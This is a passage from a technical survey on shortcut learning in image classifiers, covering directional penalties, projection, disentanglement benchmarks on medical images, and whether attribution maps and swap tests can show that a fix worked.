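They recommend drawing each entry of $r$ at random as $+1$ or $-1$. To see why, suppose moving along $v$ raises one class's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. If both entries are 1, the changes cancel and the penalty is zero, even though the shortcut affects the prediction. With random signs, the penalty averages $1^2+1^2=2$.

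The developer can also apply the penalty to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and penalized only the tench score. The network remained accurate on classes such as digital clocks, for which it needs to recognize digits.

To find the direction, they label some images as having the shortcut ($t_i=1$) or not ($t_i=0$) and compute

$$v=\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(t_i-\bar t),$$

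where the bars denote averages. This is the average activation with the shortcut minus the average without it, multiplied by a constant. The calculation has no settings to tune.

The table shows accuracy on test images that all carried the shortcut. "Shortcut added" means fine-tuning with the shortcut's typical activation added to every image, and "projection" means removing the shortcut's direction from the activations.

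| Correction | Brightness, VGG-16 | Brightness, ResNet-18 | Brightness, EfficientNet | Hidden text, VGG-16 | Hidden text, ResNet-18 | Hidden text, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 34.9% | 56.8% | 62.9% |
| Pixel penalty, full mask | 49.8% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 42.8% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Shortcut added | 69.0% | 57.4% | 54.2% | 49.5% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| Projection | 77.4% | 70.7% | 35.1% | 49.0% | 59.9% | 29.6% |
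| Penalty on the direction | 77.7% | 74.2% | 70.3% | 57.0% | 71.2% | 75.6% |

The directional penalty had the highest accuracy in every column, though its lead over projection was negligible in the first. It lowered accuracy on images without the shortcut by up to 5.5 points, as one would expect if the direction also carries some useful information. It added about 20% to VGG-16's training time, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty, because it differentiates only through the later layers.

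Like the pixel penalty, it controls only small changes, so a network could still respond to the full tint.

### When the direction is wrong

Earlier methods trained a linear classifier to tell activations with the shortcut from those without it, and used the classifier's weights as the shortcut's direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that this direction can be wrong. Because the classifier is trained to separate the two sets as well as possible, its weights also reflect whatever helps to cancel noise.

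Suppose the shortcut raises the first of two neurons by 1 and doesn't affect the second. Both neurons have noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The true direction is $(1,0)$, but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, which is 39 degrees away, because subtracting the second neuron removes much of the noise in the first. If we penalize the network's gradient along $(1,-0.8)$, a network whose gradient is $(0.8,1)$ has a penalty of zero, but its output still rises by 0.8 when the shortcut appears.

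The difference of averages avoids this problem. Dreyer and colleagues adopted it from Pahde and colleagues and checked it by adding the shortcut to images and recording how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, compared with below 0.6 for the directions from classifiers.

In a later version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues tested how much the choice matters for the penalty. They used brightened X-rays again, along with skin images in which a few melanomas had timestamps. The table shows accuracy when every test image carried the shortcut.

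| Direction used by the penalty | Brightness, ResNet-18 | Brightness, EfficientNet | Timestamp, ResNet-18 | Timestamp, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 48% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 74% | 48% | 60% | 54% |
| Difference of averages | 67% | 61% | 73% | 61% |

The difference of averages did best in three of the four columns. Pahde and colleagues suspect that in the fourth, brightness on ResNet-18, the direction overlapped with useful signals. The difference of averages also lowered accuracy on ordinary images in some cases, including from 84% to 76% for ResNet-18 on the skin images with timestamps. For real adhesive bandages in skin photographs, the choice of direction hardly affected these two networks' accuracy, but neither had relied much on the bandages.

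Averaging doesn't help when the shortcut often appears with another concept. Beards and neckties often appear together in celebrity photographs, so a direction computed for one partly encodes the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a correction that adjusts a set of directions until they are at right angles to each other, while keeping each one tied to its own concept. Removing a shortcut with the adjusted directions affected correlated concepts less than removing it with the original ones. The developer has to identify and label those concepts first.

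### Removing the direction outright

Projection replaces the activation's component along $v$ with a constant. If $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut, the layer passes on

$$a'=a-(v\cdot a)\,v+(v\cdot z)\,v .$$

Later layers cannot respond to movement along $v$, however large. Projection is to the directional penalty roughly what covering a patch is to the pixel penalty. It has a similar weakness, because it deletes everything along $v$, including any part of the core feature. If the core feature's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$, projection shortens it to 0.8 of its original length.

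A very strong penalty imposes the same limit when the rest of the network is linear, because the output can then use only what is orthogonal to $v$. In practice, the main difference is that training with the penalty also updates the later layers, so they can adjust to losing $v$. Dreyer and colleagues applied projection without retraining, and in their experiment on skin images with hidden text, it cut EfficientNet's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

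Delzer and Bender did fine-tune after projecting, and projection raised average group accuracy on all nine of their dataset variants. Neither the directional penalty nor CFKD improved it on all nine. With the pink and purple tissue images, the penalty was more accurate on one variant (81.3% against 72.1%) and projection on the other (81.5% against 75.1%). Projection also can't exclude individual classes, so removing a timestamp direction made networks worse at recognizing digital clocks.

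### A spread-out shortcut can reverse the effect of the optimizer

Spreading a shortcut over more inputs can matter even when its total strength stays the same. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Treny Ortega tested this in November 2026 with a small network that separates handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Each 14-by-14-pixel digit came with 196 extra inputs, which held a shortcut that agreed with the label 95% of the time. The shortcut occupied 4 of these inputs in one version, like a corner patch, and all 196 in the other, like a faint tint.

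The experiment compared two optimizers, which are procedures for updating a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient of the loss, which here included a penalty on squared weights. AdamW rescales the step for each weight individually and shrinks the weights in a separate operation. Treny Ortega compared the networks at equal training loss and tested them with the shortcut reversed.

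| Optimizer | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with squared-weight penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |

For SGD the two versions are the same problem in rotated coordinates, so the results match. AdamW behaves more as if each weight had its own limit $B$. A shortcut of total length 1 spread over $k$ inputs has size $1/\sqrt{k}$ on each, so the strongest response a unit can have to it is

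$$k\cdot B\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}=B\sqrt{k},$$

or $2B$ for 4 inputs and $14B$ for 196. When Treny Ortega ran SGD with a hard limit on each weight, the same reversal appeared. The advantage changed sign somewhere between 9 and 25 inputs.

AdamW's disadvantage on 196 inputs disappeared when the shortcut was twice as strong, and with agreement rates of 80% or 90% the gaps at the same training loss were at most 9 points. The network was tiny, and the shortcut had separate inputs, whereas a real tint shares its pixels with the object. Deep networks re-encode the image at every layer, so the number of pixels a shortcut covers may not predict which optimizer resists it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that settings tuned on corner patches will work for tints, especially since Ghitu and colleagues found that weight decay accounted for much of the apparent benefit of older penalties.

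### Current results on medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) compared ways of separating a shortcut from the core feature inside the network. The benchmark used three shortcuts that no mask can isolate: the stroke thickness of handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, and a weakened band of frequencies in retinal scans. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images.

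The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats images from the rare groups. An adversarial method trains a second classifier to detect the shortcut from the network's internal representation, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. The remaining methods split the representation into two halves, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts the shortcut. They penalize statistical dependence between the halves, but differ in how they measure it. The table gives AUROC on test images where the correlation between shortcut and diagnosis was reversed.

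| Training | Digits, thickness | Chest X-rays, sex | Retinal scans, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation plus rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91% | 49% | 82% |

Rebalancing accounted for most of the improvement. On the chest X-rays, the only medical task with a natural shortcut, adding distance correlation to rebalancing gained one point, well within the variation between runs. The combination was clearly more stable on the retinal scans, where results with rebalancing alone varied by about 9 points. Mutual information performed about as well without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation plus rebalancing.

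Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy did poorly because it is sensitive to the features' distribution. A more basic reason is that it measures whether the two halves of the representation have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. Two identical halves would have a discrepancy of about zero even though they are completely dependent. The results fit this explanation. With rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could identify the frequency shortcut from the diagnostic half 80% of the time, and adding the discrepancy penalty raised that to 96%. Distance correlation lowered it to 55%, close to guessing.

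The benchmark didn't include RR-ClArC, projection or any edit to color or frequency, so its results don't show how these compare with the methods it tested. The results also depend on counterexamples in the remaining 5% of the training images. The remedies made less difference at lower agreement rates. On the digits, there was no substantial gain until the rate passed 85%, but on the chest X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

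## Whether attribution maps remain a useful check after the fix

After a fix, it is natural to look at the attribution maps again, but an explanation penalty makes that check harder to interpret. This is the basis of an argument for fixing the data instead:

1. A penalty optimizes the map.
2. A map can change without a matching change in the network's behavior.
3. A clean map after such training is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the shortcut.

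Step 1 is true by definition. How weak the evidence becomes depends on how often step 2 happens. Suppose that, without a penalty, 90% of networks that ignore the patch and 10% of networks that use it have clean maps. If the two kinds of network are equally likely, a clean map raises the probability that the network ignores the patch from 50% to 90%. If penalty training raises the shares with clean maps to 95% and 80%, a clean map raises that probability only to 54%. A map that still highlights the patch would be more informative, because it would raise the probability that the network uses the patch from 50% to 80%.

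### Maps that change while predictions stay the same

For many networks, step 2 takes one line of algebra. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider classifiers that turn class scores $f_1,f_2,\dots$ into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, so the probabilities don't change. The gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any function, so a map based on one class's score can show almost any pattern. The penalty of Ross and colleagues avoids this particular problem because it uses log-probabilities, which depend only on the $p_i$.

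Other researchers have manipulated maps on purpose. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes altering a model so that its maps match a chosen target while its class probabilities stay the same on every data point. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that imperceptible changes to the image can transform the map without changing the model's output. It attributes this weakness largely to the curvature of the network's decision function. Methods that test a model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, are vulnerable too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a model can discriminate on real data and still produce innocent-looking explanations.

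A developer who adds a penalty isn't trying to deceive anyone, so these results show only that a model can produce clean maps while still using the shortcut. The earlier example of a classifier with zero gradient at every training image shows the same thing.

### Maps that improve only where training targets them

Ordinary training also provides evidence. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty for differences between an attribution map and the words that justified each label. Their simplest map was the attention in the top layer, which shows how heavily that layer draws on each word.

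They then scored several maps on how well each ranked the justifying words above the others, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. In the last column, they forced attention rollout, a map that combines attention from all layers, to match the justifying words closely.

| Map being scored | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Strict penalty on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
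| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled the score of the map it targeted but barely changed the scores of most other maps. Scores for each layer showed that only the top layer had changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that training had satisfied the penalty in that layer while the lower layers still used the other words.

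The strict penalty on rollout improved every map, but it lowered performance on reviews from four other sources by about 1.5 to 2.5 points. The looser penalty on top-layer attention raised performance on those reviews by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Greater reliance on the justifying words probably didn't cause that gain. The experiment didn't involve a known shortcut, though, and some words outside the list may have been useful evidence.

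### Comparing maps with performance on chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better maps go with better performance when a shortcut fails. Their masks mark the region that matters, so everything outside counts as potentially misleading. Besides standard training and the Ross penalty, they tried four methods:

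- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the region, differently each time the network receives the image. The test images are unaltered.
- **GradMask** penalizes the gradient outside the region, like the Ross penalty, but uses the difference between the two class scores.
- **ActDiff** compares the network's internal activations for an image $x$ and its shuffled copy $\tilde x$. It adds $\lambda\|a(x)-a(\tilde x)\|$ to the loss, where $a$ is the layer's activations.
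- **Adversarial training** uses a second network that tries to tell those two sets of activations apart, and trains the main network to prevent it.

They first generated images with either one or two crosses, and the network had to tell which. Every training image also had a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two, so the box's position was perfectly confounded with the number of crosses. They swapped the corners in the validation and test images. The standard network had an AUROC of 0 on the swapped images, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images the wrong way round.

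Masked training, ActDiff and adversarial training all solved the task, although the adversarial version was hard to train. GradMask and the Ross penalty stopped the network from following the box, but their training was unstable and the networks never reached the best performance. Networks with better maps generally performed better in this experiment. The exception was masked training, which solved the task although its maps still highlighted the box.

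The next two tests used real X-rays. In the *site* task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources. One source supplied 90% of the diseased patients in training and 10% in testing. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the sources differed visibly. In the *view* task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray beam had a similar 90% correlation with the disease. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

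To score a map, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of its strongest pixels as the mask contained, then divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.40 means that about 57% of the selected pixels fell inside the mask. The scores in the table are for input-gradient maps, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Site: AUROC | Site: overlap | View: AUROC | View: overlap |
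|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the site task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUROC and overlap, but masked training had the highest AUROC with slightly less overlap than standard training. On the view task, ActDiff had the highest AUROC, while GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than guessing. (The paper's text calls ActDiff's change in overlap on this task a minor increase, but the table shows a decrease.) Across the individual X-ray networks, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUROC. They now doubt that maps can show whether a network has learned the wrong features.

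When neither site nor view predicted the disease, there was no shortcut to remove, and standard training reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the site task and 0.76 on the view task. GradMask still improved the attribution map on the site task, raising the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUROC rose only to 0.94.

### How much the X-ray results say about each method

The poor result for the Ross penalty is weak evidence about penalties in general, because the search over settings chose the lowest strength it could on both tasks, 0.0001, which almost switched the penalty off. On the view task, the learning rate was the same as in standard training, and so was the result. On the site task, the learning rate was about a twelfth of the standard one, which may explain the lower AUROC.

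ActDiff's success on the view task has a similar problem. In a wider search, it reached 0.71 with a penalty strength of about one trillionth. Viviano and colleagues suspect that even tiny penalty strengths have a strong effect when the masks are small. But a penalty that weak should add almost nothing to the loss, so another part of the training, such as a learning rate hundreds of times lower than the standard one, may explain the improvement. Whatever the cause, the network performed much better without a better map.

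Masked training has the strongest support on the site task. Its lead in the first experiment was smaller than the variation between runs. In the second experiment, the validation set had the same correlation as the training set, as it would for most developers. Masked training then scored 0.78 on the reversed test set, compared with 0.74 for GradMask and 0.64 for standard training.

Its results on the view task are harder to trust. Only the pneumonia images had boxes, so shuffling may have scrambled the healthy images completely and turned an intact rectangle into a sign of disease. That would explain why masked training scored only 0.50 when view and disease were uncorrelated.

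### Why a map can highlight a confounder that does no harm

Networks given masked training often performed better even though their attribution maps still highlighted the confounder. On the site task, their average map emphasized the patient's shoulder, a known sign of site-specific learning, even more than the map from standard training did. This complicates the argument for fixing the data, because the maps had not been optimized during masked training and so should have been an independent check.

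Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond to similar features outside it. In the test with crosses, for example, a filter that detects the edges of a cross may also respond to the edges of a box. Suppose one cross adds 2 to the network's score, two crosses subtract 2, and a box adds 3 in either corner. An attribution map would give the box more weight than the crosses. But moving the box to the other corner would not change the score, and the network would still rank every image correctly.

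Such a response can still cause errors. With a decision threshold of zero, the scores of 5 and 1 would put every image in the same class. AUROC would not reveal this failure because it measures only ranking. If only some images had a box, the response would also affect the ranking, which may be why patches still misled Nauta and colleagues' repaired network. An attribution map can show that a network responds to a region, but not whether the response will lead to wrong predictions.

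### Auditing with a different attribution method

One option is to penalize one kind of map and check another, as *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) did on Decoy MNIST. The last four columns show the percentage of pixels in the gray square that each kind of map highlighted.

| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
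|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.9% | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on input gradient | 98.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 97.4% | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Edited copies | 98.9% | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Each penalty worked best on the map it targeted, so Friedrich and colleagues warn against judging a network by that map alone. After the gradient penalty and after training on edited copies, the network was as accurate as one that never saw the squares, so the LIME maps probably overstated its reliance on the square. Friedrich and colleagues instead take the remaining highlights as evidence that the networks still relied on it.

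Friedrich and colleagues recommend penalizing several maps at once. Combining the two penalties in the table reduced the GradCAM score to 3.1 and left the input-gradient score at zero, with 98.1% accuracy. But penalizing a map means it can no longer be used for an independent audit. The neighborhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues should make a clean gradient map more meaningful, but only for changes within that neighborhood.

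The second method must also produce maps that depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. They compared these methods to edge detectors, which need no trained model.

Even methods that do depend on the model can highlight a shortcut the model doesn't use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to rely on an artificial tag and others to ignore it. They gave both kinds of network images with the tag and compared each resulting map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For networks that classified dog breeds, the input-gradient maps' similarity to this ideal was 0.71 when the network used the tag and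 0.76 when it didn't, so the maps didn't help tell the two kinds apart.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Even when participants knew about possible spurious signals, those who saw attribution maps didn't conclusively reject the faulty model. Only participants who saw scores for named concepts did.

### When a plausible map means something

In *VISFIS* (2022), Ying, Hase and Bansal give the most favorable evidence for supervising explanations. They trained networks to answer questions about images, using annotations of the objects that mattered. Their method combined four objectives, including accurate answers from the important objects alone and low attribution on the other objects. On one dataset, it raised accuracy from 39.1% to 43.8% under a changed distribution of answers. With random annotations, accuracy was 33.3%, so the content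 of the annotations mattered.

But a map's agreement with the annotations predicted a correct answer only when the map was also *faithful*, meaning it reflected what the network used. To measure faithfulness, Ying and colleagues kept or removed the highlighted objects and recorded the change in the network's confidence. Among the most faithful maps, the network was right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among the least faithful, accuracy was almost the same whether agreement was high or low. A developer therefore has to test the network's behavior to know whether a map is worth reading.

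They also tried to predict which networks would do well on the changed distribution. Ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.86 with performance there, and adding their measures of correct reasoning didn't improve the prediction. Ordinary accuracy can still miss shortcuts, however. In the X-ray experiment with matching correlations, standard training scored 0.96 on the site validation set and 0.64 on the test set.

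A behavioral measure, which checked whether answers stayed the same when irrelevant objects were added, also failed to predict performance, with a correlation of only 0.16. In these datasets, the link between question types and answers shifted, and adding irrelevant objects does not test that link. A behavioral test has to change the feature that will mislead the network.

### Swap tests

When the shortcut is known, a swap test can check whether a network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on their networks with signals such as a tag. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had not assigned to the signal's class, added the signal, and counted how many moved into that class. They classed a network as reliant if more than 85% moved and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal they tested. They used these classifications as the ground truth for evaluating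 attribution maps.

The result of a patch test depends on whether patches are removed or added. When Nauta and colleagues removed patches from benign images, 21.1% of the original network's predictions changed, compared with 0.6% for the network retrained on inpainted images. Adding patches to malignant images, however, still flipped a third of the retrained network's correct predictions to benign. A developer who tested only removal would have thought the repair almost complete and missed this more dangerous error.

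Counting changed predictions can also hide smaller effects. Adding a patch lowered the original network's probability of malignancy by 0.4 on average and the retrained network's by about 0.2, but many of those shifts did not cross the threshold. Both the count and the average shift are worth reporting, along with the result of a control edit that covers the same area. If no predictions change in a test of 30 images, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, compared with about 0.8% in a test of 361 images.

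Training can weaken a swap test too. A network trained on pasted patches may pass a test that uses the same patches and the same editing program, then fail on a patch with a new color. The test should use patches not in the training set and, if possible, a different way of inserting them. A swap test still has an advantage over a map because it measures the behavior the developer wants to change.

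If editing is difficult, real counterexamples can be a first check. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by finding examples that contain a cue but not its usual label. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, it may be using the cue. The method then tests suspected cues with edited text. This screen can't work on ISIC, where no malignant image has a patch.

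Delzer and Bender note that counterfactual images, like those in counterfactual knowledge distillation, can also reveal a shortcut. If an image generator changes the network's prediction by adding a patch and leaving the lesion alone, the network is probably using the patch.

### Unconfounded test data and the remaining use of maps

A swap test covers only the shortcut that the developer changes. Labeled images from an environment where the correlation is absent or reversed can expose other failures too. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing model settings on images from a different environment, and note that the developer doesn't have to know exactly how it differs. But a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cause, because a new hospital may have different scanners and patients as well as different tags.

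Maps can help narrow down the cause, especially if they were not used in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set, then added it to test pictures of ships. As that share grew, the networks mistook more of the ships for dogs and the maps concentrated more on the patch, so the maps agreed with the swap test.

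*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes auditing models with attribution maps after a data fix. Its method, OSCAR, compares maps across three models to estimate how much one of them relies on a shortcut. If the estimate is high, the developer retrains with counterexamples or balanced data and repeats the audit until the estimate falls below a preset threshold. Repeating the audit until a model passes also selects for clean maps, although much less directly than an explanation penalty does. The audit is meant to supplement accuracy tests on new data, which would help catch a model that passed the audit by luck.

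Averaging maps over a dataset can hide a shortcut whose position varies between images, as with the ISIC patches. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) instead groups images with similar maps, then intervenes on the highlighted regions inside the trained network to see whether its performance changes. For a shortcut nobody has noticed, the choice of images is just as important. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps could reveal a visible tag when people knew to look for it and inspected images that contained it, but gave no reliable warning on images without the tag.
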